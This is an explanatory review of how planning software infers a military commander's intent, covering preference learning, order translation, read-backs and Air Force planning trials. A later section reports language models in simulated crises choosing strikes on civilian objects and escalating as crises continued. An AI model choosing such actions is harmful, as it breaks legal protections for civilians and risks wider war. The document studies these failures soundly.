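Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to 12 weeks of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, a total of over 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance the driver took. Always predicting the fastest route matched 72%, so the learned preferences helped only a little. The researchers had excluded about 30% of the trips for being too short, too circular or too noisy, and a driver's purpose may be hardest to infer on those trips.

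A driver's destination is closer to what a planner needs from a commander. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used similar data to predict that destination from a partly completed route.

Commanders produce far less data than taxi drivers. One mission might include a dozen route choices under conditions that never recur. Engineers could pool the choices of many commanders, as the taxi study pooled its drivers, but then the planner would learn what the average commander wants rather than what the commander using it wants.

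### Learning rules from demonstrations

Learning weights is a poor way to capture a rule such as the ban on flying over the camp. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues instead infer temporal logic formulas from examples of people doing a task correctly. Each formula combines three kinds of rules: a condition must hold throughout, a subtask must happen at some point, or one subtask must come before another.

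The convoy order originally left out the crossing constraint, which is an ordering rule. The planner could suggest this constraint itself if it had records of earlier missions in which an aircraft always checked a crossing before any truck entered it.

The method applies Bayes' rule to formulas. Each extra rule in a formula doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that complies with the whole formula. The reasoning is that people would sometimes break a rule by accident if it weren't a real requirement, so consistent compliance is evidence for it. One demonstration that breaks the formula cancels about four that comply, so an occasional sloppy example doesn't rule the formula out.

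In a simulation, a vehicle had to visit five places, three of them in a fixed order, and avoid threats. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the software's top five candidates. The researchers then recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. The software recovered the correct rules under one set of prior assumptions about ordering, but under another it added a rule that the fork must go down before the spoon. Nobody had required that order, but people had followed it in 67 of the 71 demonstrations.

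A planner could make the same mistake with a unit's habits. If the aircraft had always approached crossings from the north because their base was there, the planner might infer that they had to, and then reject a good approach to the ford from another direction.

Counterexamples help with this. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to learn from unacceptable examples too, and a commander supplies one every time they reject a plan. The paper also applied the method to large combat flying exercises, where its predictions for one example mission agreed well with the judgments of an expert acting as commander. In both versions, someone must define in advance what the software can detect, such as "aircraft at the crossing", and it cannot learn rules about anything else.

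### Replanning and operators' priorities

People also reveal their priorities when they change a plan already under way. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) defines intent as a trade-off between moving quickly, stealthily and efficiently. Each of the three has its own colour. The operator picks a blend of them on a screen, and the software colours every route according to its costs. If an enemy moves closer to a stealthy route, the route's colour changes even though its path hasn't.

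The robot can then offer a new route, and the operator either switches to it or keeps the current one. It offers one at regular intervals, when the current route no longer matches the chosen blend, and when a new route would pass an obstacle on the other side. The operator can also pause the robot and replan at any time.

A planner has to interpret these responses in context. An operator who switches routes because the old one has become exposed has changed the plan to keep the same intent. One who stays on the exposed route may now care more about speed, or may be too busy to look. An unprompted pause is probably better evidence of intent than either response. Shaikh and Goodrich had tested the triggers only in simulation and planned a user study, so their list is a proposal about when people would want to replan.

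Schneider also used an existing ranking algorithm to estimate how the drone operators ordered their quality goals. The estimates were acceptable by the study's own rules of thumb.

Schneider also criticises older "associate systems", which researchers have tried in aircraft, helicopters and command posts. These systems monitor the crew's actions and infer its goals using a network of probabilities that experts build by hand. Their designers assume that operators will pursue their goals by the expected methods. Operators also find it hard to see or correct the system's estimate. For the convoy, a display that reads "safest, 0.94" would at least show the commander an estimate to correct.

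### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

If the fastest road is also the most sheltered, a commander who takes it reveals nothing about whether speed or shelter matters more. The same ambiguity affects every method here. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a fundamental feature of inferring rewards from behaviour.

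*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that software can perform almost as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering the expert's true reward. That may be enough as long as conditions stay the same. But commanders state their intent for the cases in which conditions change, and two rewards that lead to the same decision about the bridge may lead to different decisions about the ford.

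Another response is to watch the person in more varied conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for one standard model of noisy choice, behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. For the convoy, this means offering the commander choices in which speed and shelter conflict. The machine would learn more from a few such choices before take-off than from a long record of missions in which the two went together.

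The planner can also avoid committing to a single reward. *Offline Inverse RL* describes recent work that computes the set of all rewards compatible with the behaviour and leaves the choice between them for later. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds that ambiguity harms some uses but not others. If every reward in the set favours surveying the ford, the planner doesn't need to identify the right one. If they favour different plans, it may have to ask the commander, whose words can help distinguish goals that fit the actions equally well.

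### Separating goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a problem that no amount of observation can solve. It treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, which are what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many different combinations of wants and ways of acting on them produce exactly the same behaviour.

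Suppose a commander always chooses the sheltered road. They might want shelter and choose well, want exposure but plan so badly that they always pick the worst option, or want nothing in particular and take sheltered roads by reflex. All three explanations predict the same choice on every map, so watching the commander in new terrain doesn't help distinguish them. Cao and colleagues' result avoids this problem only because it assumes a particular model of how people choose.

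Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple theories doesn't rule out the second and third explanations, though most people would dismiss both as far-fetched. Adding "and they do it by reflex" to a full description of what someone does makes it only slightly longer. A true account of the person's values and biases is likely to be longer than that, so a preference for simplicity can favour the wrong explanation.

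Inferring intent is still possible, but the result shows that it requires assumptions about people that data cannot supply. The noisy-choice model assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which is reasonable for a trained officer. A commander's answer to a question is also behaviour, so inferring intent from it requires assuming that the answer is sincere and well considered.

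### Confident errors

Reasonable assumptions can still be wrong in a particular case. Skalse and Abate point out that every method of inferring preferences from behaviour needs a model of how the two are related, and that the real relationship is too complex for any model to capture fully. A planner with a wrong model can become more confident in a wrong inference about intent as it receives more evidence.

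The 0.94 probability of "safest" depends on the assumption that the commander was choosing between two usable roads. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the commander has heard that all the exposed roads are blocked, and would therefore swap every time, whatever their priorities. The probability of "safest" after two swaps then falls from 0.94 to 0.75.

After five swaps, the original model gives "safest" a probability of 0.999. The model that includes blocked roads gives 0.70, lower than after two swaps, because blocked roads would produce such a consistent run. A planner using the original model would keep sending the convoy by the slow road long after the ridge had reopened, even with daylight running out.

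## Inferring intent from orders and conversation

Orders and conversation can give the reason for a choice, which the choice alone does not show. The commander who kept choosing the valley road, for example, could have said that the ridge road was blocked. Before a machine planner can use that statement, software has to translate it. The software must match names to things on its map, classify each statement as a goal, a constraint or a fact, and assign a value to words such as "quickly". It must also detect what the commander left out.

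One kind of translator is a model trained to pick entries from a fixed list of goals and constraints. Because it can only use the list, it can't make up new constraints or record unusual ones that the list leaves out. The alternative is to let a general language model write the entries itself, which allows it to record unusual constraints but also to make some up.

### From a written strategy to goals and constraints

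*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2022) describes a fixed-list translator for the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. The translator represents commander's intent as goals and constraints, with no separate entry for purpose.

The researchers recruited 230 people online. Each saw a map of 21 territories on which two opponents had already placed their troops, and then placed 14 of their own. Participants scored six goals from −100 to 100. For "maximize battles", 100 meant fighting as often as possible and −100 as rarely as possible. They also chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on the red continent, and then described their strategy in their own words, using 99 words on average. This produced 1,053 examples, each pairing a written strategy with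 the writer's own record of the goals and constraints behind it.

That is a small number for training a language model, so the researchers made more. They generated 4,000 random sets of goals and constraints and used templates to turn each set into text. A second program paraphrased the sentences, and a filter threw out paraphrases that barely changed the original or replaced an important word, such as the name of a continent. The researchers also paraphrased the human descriptions.

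The translator was RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its input was the description and the troop placements. For each goal it picked one of five bands between −100 and 100, and for each of eight slots it picked one of 190 constraints, including a blank. Because the constraints were listed in no particular order, the training procedure found the best match between predictions and answers before counting errors.

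For the test, 114 people read descriptions from a set of 30 that the model had not seen, and marked what they thought the author's goals and constraints were. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was given the same explanation and worked example as the people.

| Reader | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

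The trained model's lead over both was statistically significant, but its goal score was still poor. Guessing at random among the five bands would get 1.2 goals right, so the people did little better than chance. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that participants used the scale differently, with one person's 60 meaning the same as another's 90. Neither a person nor a model can tell from the text alone how a participant used the scale.

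The model also had the advantage of learning from about a thousand examples how people in this study expressed themselves, while the other readers had seen only one. The writers had filled in the list of goals and constraints before writing, so they may have echoed its wording, whereas a commander writing an order has no such list in mind. Training first on the extra template texts raised accuracy on constraints only modestly, from about 66% to 68%, and paraphrasing those texts did not raise it further.

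Several generations of much stronger models have replaced GPT-3.5, so its score does not show how well a general model would do now. Newer planning software, such as the spacecraft planner OrbitTAMP, relies on general models for this step.

### The plan a team agreed on

Teams often agree on a plan by discussing it, and somebody then has to retype it for the machines. In *Inferring Team Task Plans from Human Meetings*, Kim, Chacha and Shah (2015) tried to infer the agreed plan from the discussion. In one exercise, teams used a web tool to decide when robots, medical crews and a mechanic would go to each of eight rooms. People in such discussions mention only part of the plan at a time, make mistakes and change their minds.

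The software received each message as a list of actions in the order mentioned, not as raw text. The list included any slips and did not record whether the writer was proposing, accepting or rejecting an action.

Its generative model describes how a final plan could have produced those messages. Each message names a few actions from the plan and gives their relative order, so the plan's second and fourth steps become "first this, then that". Occasionally a message names an action from the wrong step or reverses two actions. The software uses Bayes' rule to infer the plan from the messages.

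A short conversation fits a great many plans, so the prior matters a lot. Kim and colleagues based theirs on logic:

P(plan) ∝ e^α if the plan is valid, and 1 if it is not

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α (alpha) is a positive number. A plan is valid if it reaches the goals without breaking a constraint, and a standard program can check this. Checking a plan generally takes less computation than producing one, so the software can try many plans. It moves, adds or removes an action in a candidate plan, and usually keeps the change if the plan becomes more probable.

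Suppose two officers discuss the ford in a chat. One writes that the trucks should go in and an aircraft should then check the depth, and a moment later reverses the sequence. The model ignores the order of the messages, so it gives the correction no more weight than the mistake, and the two plans fit the chat equally well. But only the plan in which the aircraft goes first satisfies the crossing constraint. With α set to 2, that plan is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, so its probability is 0.88.

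In experiments with 96 people, the method inferred the final plans with an average accuracy of 86%. That figure excludes any errors software would make in converting the raw chat into lists of actions. The prior helps only to the extent that the specification is correct. If nobody had written down the crossing constraint, both plans would be valid and the prior would not break the tie between them. If a team knowingly agrees to break a constraint, the prior makes the team's actual plan seem less likely, but does not rule it out.

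### Reading an instruction in the light of actions

Instructions are often ambiguous on their own but clear to anyone who can see what the speaker is doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that uses both the speaker's words and actions as evidence. It assumes that the speaker has a joint plan for the two of them, carries out their own part, and mentions only some of what the assistant should do.

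The software works out such a joint plan for each possible goal. It then uses the noisy-choice model to estimate how likely a person with that plan would be to act as the speaker did, and a language model to estimate how likely they would be to use the speaker's words. The software combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule, and the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible.

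Suppose the aircraft have reported the bridge destroyed. The commander turns the convoy south and radios, "Check the crossing." The commander may want the aircraft to check the bridge again, in case part of it will still bear a truck, or to look at the ford for the first time. The planner starts by giving the bridge a probability of 0.7 because the order named it. A commander interested in the ford would turn the trucks south with probability 0.9, and one interested in the bridge would do so with probability 0.1. If the words fit both places equally well, the turn south raises the ford's probability from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, whereas software that used only the words would send the aircraft back to the bridge.

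The method updates its estimate of the speaker's goal using only what the speaker says and does, not the assistant's own behaviour. Otherwise, an assistant that has been waiting might reason that a good joint plan would have had it moving by now if the speaker needed help, and conclude that no help is needed. An aircraft circling the bridge could then keep circling indefinitely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 25 household tasks and 30 puzzles in which a person and a robot use keys to open doors and reach one of four gems. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and the robot works out which one they need. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and the robot fetches both.

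| Method | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Same, household tasks | Share of chosen help that was right, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V, a general model of 2023 | 0.29 | not tested | 0.39 |
| People | 0.67 | not tested | 0.83 |

Some puzzles don't contain enough information to identify the goal, so a perfect score in the first column is impossible. Plans based on words alone took 26% longer in the puzzles and 33% longer in the household tasks. Two simpler programs that took instructions literally did even worse. GPT-4V saw only a final picture and the instruction, and much better models now exist, so its row is mostly of historical interest.

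The method considers every possible goal in turn, which is feasible for four gems but would not be for everything a commander might want. The assistant also had no way to ask what the speaker meant, whereas a lieutenant with a working radio would ask.

### Instructions as evidence of what people value

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. A model should therefore treat an instruction as evidence of what someone wants, and read it together with earlier conversations and other context.

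The Spec also limits how far a model may go in inferring intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that rejects purely literal instruction-following because it fails in cases nobody anticipated. The passage also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that puts the model's judgment in place of the person's. The model can point out a consequence the person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made. A planner that followed this rule could say that it expected the commander to send the trucks to the ford, but could not send them there based on that prediction.

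Under the revised Spec's new section on context, preferences that a model has inferred may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site. The model should keep what a person said separate from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. By these rules, the commander's road swaps hold for those two legs, but the inferred preference for safety, even at 0.94, could not override the written priority on an early arrival for the rest of the journey.

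When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed.

These rules describe intended behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The order that doesn't mention the ford is a hard case, and a commander shouldn't count on the software to notice the omission unprompted.

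### The read-back

Officers check understanding with a backbrief, in which a subordinate describes their plan and the senior commander confirms that it fits the intent. Holder recommends something similar for robots, so that a person can confirm that the robot has the right goal and priorities. In a read-back, the machine states the intent it has inferred, and the commander corrects it before the planner acts.

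Repeating the order word for word shows only that the text arrived. A paraphrase is better evidence that the software interpreted the order correctly, provided the software generates it from the goals and constraints the planner will use. A summary of the original order could be accurate even if those goals and constraints were wrong. Each line of the paraphrase should also show whether the commander stated it or the machine inferred it.

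Even an accurate paraphrase of the convoy order would leave out the ford, because the order does. To find the ford, the planner can delete the bridge from a copy of its map and plan again for the same purpose. The new plan goes through the ford, so the ford goes into the read-back:

| Machine's understanding | Where it comes from | Commander's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The convoy must reach the hospital by 18:00 | Stated | Correct |
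| The aircraft survey the north bridge by 16:00 to find out whether loaded ambulances can cross | Survey stated, load inferred | Correct |
| Neither aircraft flies directly above the tents in the camp | Ban stated, boundary inferred | No, stay far enough away that people there can't hear the engines |
| If the bridge is unusable, one aircraft surveys the ford to the south | Inferred from the purpose and the map | Yes, and no truck enters the ford until the survey shows that it is passable |
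| What to do about the ford if the radio link is down | Blank | Survey it anyway, then return to radio range and report |

The commander had not thought of the ford and, after seeing it, added the crossing constraint missing from the order. A commander who knew that the banks were mined would have responded to the same line by forbidding use of the ford. Either answer takes a few seconds to give before take-off, but is much harder to get once the aircraft are over a destroyed bridge with two hours of daylight left.

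A read-back this long suits the planning stage, when, as Holder notes, there is more time to check understanding. In flight, the software should read back only what has changed, such as "Bridge destroyed, sending one aircraft to the ford, passing west of the camp." The commander's reply also needs to be clear. Holder cites a study of talk in an operating room, where silence had several meanings and an acknowledgement sometimes came so late that nobody could be sure what it referred to. If the commander says "fine" after three messages, the software should check which one they meant.

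### How the translation goes wrong

A paraphrase can read well and still change the meaning. The filter in the Risk study had to remove sentences in which the paraphrasing program had swapped a key word. A swapped continent is easy to catch, but a requirement reworded as a prediction is harder to notice. Suppose an order bars trucks from crossing a ford until an aircraft has confirmed that the ford is passable. A read-back might say, "An aircraft will confirm that the ford is passable before the trucks arrive." Most people would accept that sentence, but it no longer forbids the trucks to cross if the aircraft is late.

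Software can also invent constraints. Tambwekar and colleagues had to tell ChatGPT when it made up kinds of constraint that were not on their list. These were easy to spot because the list was fixed. In a record that a language model writes freely, an invented rule such as "aircraft stay north of the river" looks like all the others, and it rules out the ford before anyone sees a plan that uses it. Such inventions are easier to find if every constraint must be recorded with the words it came from or labeled "inferred".

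Military terms cause another kind of error because people interpret them differently. The officers in Shattuck's experiment disagreed over the meaning of "delay", and a pilot ordered to "hold at the bridge" would circle there, while an infantry unit would keep possession of it. One remedy is a restricted language, such as the Controlled English that Holder describes. Its developers paired the software with a working intelligence analyst and took the language's rules and vocabulary from that analyst. Such a language leaves less room for misreading, but commanders have to learn it and keep to it under pressure.

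The result may also depend on phrasing that the commander thought unimportant. "Get the convoy in before dark" and "the convoy arrives by 18:00" can mean the same thing to the person who wrote the order, but software might treat the first as a preference and the second as a hard deadline. Engineers can test for this by rewording an order several ways, translating each version and comparing the results. Any difference is worth asking the commander about. Matching results are weaker evidence that the software has inferred the intent correctly, because if the original order left out a detail, such as a ford, every rewording will leave it out too.

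## Generating plans and checking them against the intent

Once the commander has answered the read-back, the planner can use the resulting intent to build courses of action, either alone or with the commander. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a planner take turns building a plan, and either can propose the next change. The commander might station one aircraft near the bridge as a radio relay, and the planner would then route the other around the camp and show when it reaches the ford. If the commander delays the second aircraft's departure, the planner reschedules everything that depends on it.

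### Planning by turns

NASA used a planner of this kind, called MAPGEN, for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004. The science team regularly asked for more observations than a rover had the time, power or memory to make, and staff on Earth had to turn the requests into a plan for the next Martian day. MAPGEN kept track of timing rules and activities that could not overlap. If a staff member moved a drive later, the software shifted the activities tied to it and changed as little else as it could. It could also fill in the plan by itself, taking requests in order of priority. The staff set those priorities and made the final decision on what went into the plan.

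The mission did not leave all the planning to the software, partly because nobody could write down everything that made one day's plan better than another. The staff also had to understand the plan well enough to defend it before it went to Mars, which is difficult when the software produces the whole plan at once. They tended instead to add requests a few at a time. The convoy's commander also can't express everything that matters about getting patients to a hospital in two priorities and three constraints, and has less time to solve the problem.

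*Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019), a dissertation from the German armed forces' university in Munich, applies mixed-initiative planning to helicopter missions with uncrewed aircraft. The helicopter crew plans a mission and replans it in flight. Strenzke argues that designers can hardly know in advance whether a person or the software will be better at a given part of the problem, so either should be able to start changing the plan or carrying it out.

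Eight German Army aviators flew full simulated missions with and without the planner, and on the whole found its advice more helpful than hindering. Strenzke acknowledges that eight people are too few for firm statistics and relies mainly on their opinions, which may not reflect whether the planner improved their missions. A test of that size can still expose faults. There is a 90% chance that at least one of eight pilots will run into a fault that would trouble one pilot in four, though the chance falls to about 15% for a fault that would trouble one in 50.

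### Search, simulation and language models

Search-based planning software tries many combinations of positions, routes and timings and keeps the best. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) applies this to ground battles already under way. The system looks for better starting configurations and evaluates the alternatives in parallel. When there isn't time to finish, it can show the commander results as they come in. How to group those results so that a decision-maker can use them is still an open question.

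Simulating a candidate plan shows how it might turn out. Officers have usually had to do this before an operation because their command software has no simulator. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army project to add one, so that a commander can try out courses of action during the fighting. The full system is still in development.

Language models can take the intent in the commander's own words. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes an early example, COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich presented in 2024. They included military doctrine in the model's input instead of retraining it. A commander enters the mission as text or images and gets courses of action back within seconds. But such models can write a fluent plan that sends an aircraft farther than its fuel allows.

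Newer systems combine the three methods. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does so for simulated air strikes. One program searches for routes that avoid the defences, and a second estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration. A planner then assigns actions and timings to each aircraft. A rule-based checker looks for violations, such as too little ammunition, and sends any it finds back to the planner for repair. Finally, the plan runs in a simulator against an opponent that predicts where the most important aircraft will go and directs its fire accordingly.

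How well a plan does in simulation can depend on the opponent. In the easier of two scenarios, plans by the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded 67% of the time when another general language model, GLM-5, ran the defence, but only 4% of the time against the purpose-built opponent. The size of that gap is uncertain because the results against GLM-5 are all multiples of one third, as they would be if each came from only three runs. Even so, a commander who hears that a plan "worked in simulation" should ask which opponent it faced.

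Huang and colleagues rank the finished plans by success, defined as destroying the main target, by cost, and by how closely the aircraft kept to their planned paths. The commander's intent guides the search for routes at the start, but the final score does not measure whether the plan still serves that intent.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* proposes similar criteria: probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The design simulates each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action, so the top-ranked plan could still fail against the second most likely. The software must also explain each predicted outcome and show in which phase an advantage or a problem appears. In this design, precision matters most in mission analysis, the first step, in which staff work out what the order requires, because errors there produce flawed plans.

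Current language models are patchy at that step. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents that included orders, intelligence and the commander's guidance. Each model wrote an analysis of up to 3,000 words, and another model graded it against requirements written by experts, 1,257 in all. The best model met 62% of them.

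The models met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts and 33% when they had to infer it. They did best on the limits that the operation had to respect (72%) and much worse on decision points (38%) and the information the commander would need for later decisions (31%). About six in ten failures were omissions. One analysis mentioned "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments, so a reader wouldn't know which governments to contact. A model with these results would probably include the camp ban in its convoy plan but leave out the need to find out how deep the ford is.

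There is no human score for comparison because the planners who took part only graded analyses and didn't write any. Four of them graded the same sample and agreed only moderately, so some of the missing 38% reflects differences of opinion among the graders. A content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 partway through every analysis of one crisis and four of the five analyses of another, so a commander should check before the mission whether a filter will stop the software from planning it.

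### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning tools with its own staff in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In a typical round, six companies and a team of military programmers spend two weeks building and testing software for one small part of battle management. Operators work through simulated problems, and the Air Force compares the results with those of people working without the software.

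In DASH 2, in July 2025, the tools had to choose weapons and aircraft for given targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), they produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the tools about 400 times as fast per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, calls them 16 times as fast. The two figures probably measure different parts of the work, but neither is defined.

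Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than staff could read. DefenseScoop reports that the tools ranked their solutions by the commander's intent, but the published accounts don't describe how the tools represented that intent or show whether the commander would have ranked the solutions the same way.

Some of the plans would not have worked. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account by Henley, reports that the software was as accurate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general gives the example of a plan that relies on an infrared sensor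 in cloudy weather.

An officer explains in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some of the wrong answers occurred because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data, which people take into account without being told to. The convoy order had the same kind of gap because it did not include an instruction to check the depth of a river.

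DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tools had to build fuller courses of action than before, including the supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that they took under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

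That comparison favoured the machines. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables of weapons data, but the people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% figure had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the text into a form its software could use. A staff officer with a new order and an hour to plan would not have material prepared in this way. Weather was again missing from the simulation, so the organisers announced its effects themselves.

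The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. If seven tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93% through luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the Air Force hasn't published how many plans it scored or how it scored them.

A plan can also be viable without fitting the commander's intent. A plan to fly both aircraft home from the destroyed bridge is viable because it has enough fuel, a clear route and no timing conflicts, but it leaves the convoy without a way across. None of the published DASH figures would distinguish that plan from one that sends an aircraft to the ford. The tools also did not produce complete plans. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process, and Ohlund said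 that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 2026 rounds were more ambitious, but their published results are more limited. In May, an experiment called MASH chained three tools from different companies. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched weapons to it, and the third added the supporting forces. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain as saying that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports no overall results beyond Ohlund's remark that early trends resembled those of the earlier rounds and that analysis was continuing.

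Another DASH in July 2026 changed the rules of engagement partway through, which is a good test of whether a planner detects a changed constraint. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the data collection but gives no figures for speed or viability.

### Unlawful and escalatory plans

A viable plan can still be illegal or start a wider war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three general-purpose language models choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three chose to attack civilian objects, which violates the legal duty to distinguish them from military targets. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so an organisation's choice of model affects its legal risk. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average value on Drinkall's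 scale of expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Checking only a planner's first proposal could therefore miss more harmful ones later in the crisis.

These were public models from 2025 or earlier, not adapted for military use. Newer models still make related mistakes. In one MA-Bench scenario, the analysis must keep an operation to protect civilians separate from regime-change plans that national leaders have not approved, because confusing the two would support the enemy's claim of an invasion. Across all ten scenarios, the models made 28% of the most serious mistakes on the experts' lists. Unconfirmed reports are a bad basis for choosing a target, but the models often treated them as fact.

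Simple instructions may reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted an earlier war game in which copies of one model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chooses from 27 kinds of action, which score from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They ran the game ten times for each variation:

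| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| 50 words of advice about escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write out a de-escalation strategy before it acted reduced escalation the most, while general advice had little effect. Even with that instruction, the countries escalated somewhat. Their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

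Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model, Mistral 7B, is limited evidence for that conclusion, even though they chose it as a hard case because its makers had done little to train it away from harmful output. The game also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A planner can always avoid escalation by doing nothing, so a commander who adds an instruction to avoid escalation needs to check that the plans still serve the mission's purpose.

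### Constraints, then purpose, then assumptions

Whoever has the authority to approve a plan can check it in a fixed order, starting with the constraints. Software can do most of the constraint check, and a plan that fails goes no further. Checking constraints first also helps people judge a plan honestly, since someone who has already seen how much time it saves may look for reasons to excuse a violation.

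Checking a plan against the purpose means working out what will be true at the end if every step works, and comparing that with the purpose. The commander has to do this, because a planner that has inferred the wrong purpose would check its plan against that wrong purpose and approve it.

The checker examines assumptions last because they take the most work to check, and few plans should remain by then. For each assumption, the checker determines what happens if it is false, whether that would change the choice of plan, and whether anyone can find out in time.

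Suppose the aircraft report the destroyed bridge at 16:00 and the planner offers three plans. Plan A sends one aircraft straight across the camp to the ford, which is four minutes faster than going around. Plan B stops the convoy where it is until morning, with both aircraft overhead in good radio contact. Plan C sends one aircraft around the west side of the camp, out of earshot, while the other relays its signal. The convoy drives south in the meantime and waits at the ford for the result.

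| Plan | Constraints | Purpose | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breaks the camp constraint | Not checked | Not checked |
| B | Breaks none | Fails, because the convoy misses 18:00 | Not checked |
| C | Breaks none if the commander orders the convoy south | Convoy arrives at 17:50 | Safe riverbank, a camera that can judge depth, travel times |

Plan B, waiting until morning, would not achieve the commander's purpose, but the commander should keep it in reserve because it is the only option left if the ford is impassable.

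Plan C assumes that the convoy could spend the night at the ford as safely as anywhere else. If that is true, the plan is worth 76 with the earlier utilities. If the riverbank is exposed and a night there is worth 20 instead of 40, the total falls to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. That is still above Plan B's 40, so the commander can prepare for a bad night on the riverbank without changing the plan.

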